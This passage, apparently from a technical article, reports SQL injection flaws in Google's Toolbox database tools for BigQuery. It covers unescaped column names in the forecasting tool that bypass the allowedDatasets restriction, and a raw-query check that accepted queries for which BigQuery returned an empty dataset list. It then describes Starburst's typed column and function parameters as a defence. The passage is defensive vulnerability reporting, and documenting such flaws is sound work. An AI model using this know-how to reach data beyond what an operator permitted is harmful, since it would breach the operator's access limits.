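Toolbox also comes with prebuilt tools, whose queries Google wrote. OSV's *CVE-2026-15829* (2026) describes an injection flaw in one of them, `bigquery-forecast`, which predicts future values from a table in Google's BigQuery database. The tool took three arguments that named columns and pasted them, unescaped, into quoted strings in its SQL. The flaw has a severity of 8.6 and affects versions 0.13.0 to 1.3.0.

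An operator can restrict Toolbox to certain BigQuery datasets with the `allowedDatasets` setting. The forecasting tool applied this restriction only to the argument that supplied the historical data, not to the finished query, so an injected column name could make the query read tables in other datasets. The Doris server had the same weakness.

Checking the finished query wouldn't necessarily have been enough. Intruder, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, lists another flaw in Toolbox's raw-query tool for BigQuery. The tool had BigQuery list the datasets a query would use, without running the query. For some unusual queries BigQuery returned an empty list, and Toolbox allowed those queries. This flaw affects versions 0.16.1 to 1.4.0, so upgrading from 1.3.0 to 1.4.0 moves an operator out of the first flaw's range but not this one's. In both cases, a BigQuery account with access only to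 the permitted datasets would have kept the query out of the others.

The data company Starburst has extended typed parameters to column and function names. In Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples*, the operator fixes the tables in the configuration and declares a column name as a `COLUMN_REF`. The server checks the column against its table and can refuse one that doesn't exist before it builds the query, so an operator who needs a variable column doesn't have to paste text into the query. `FUNCTION_REF` works similarly for function names.
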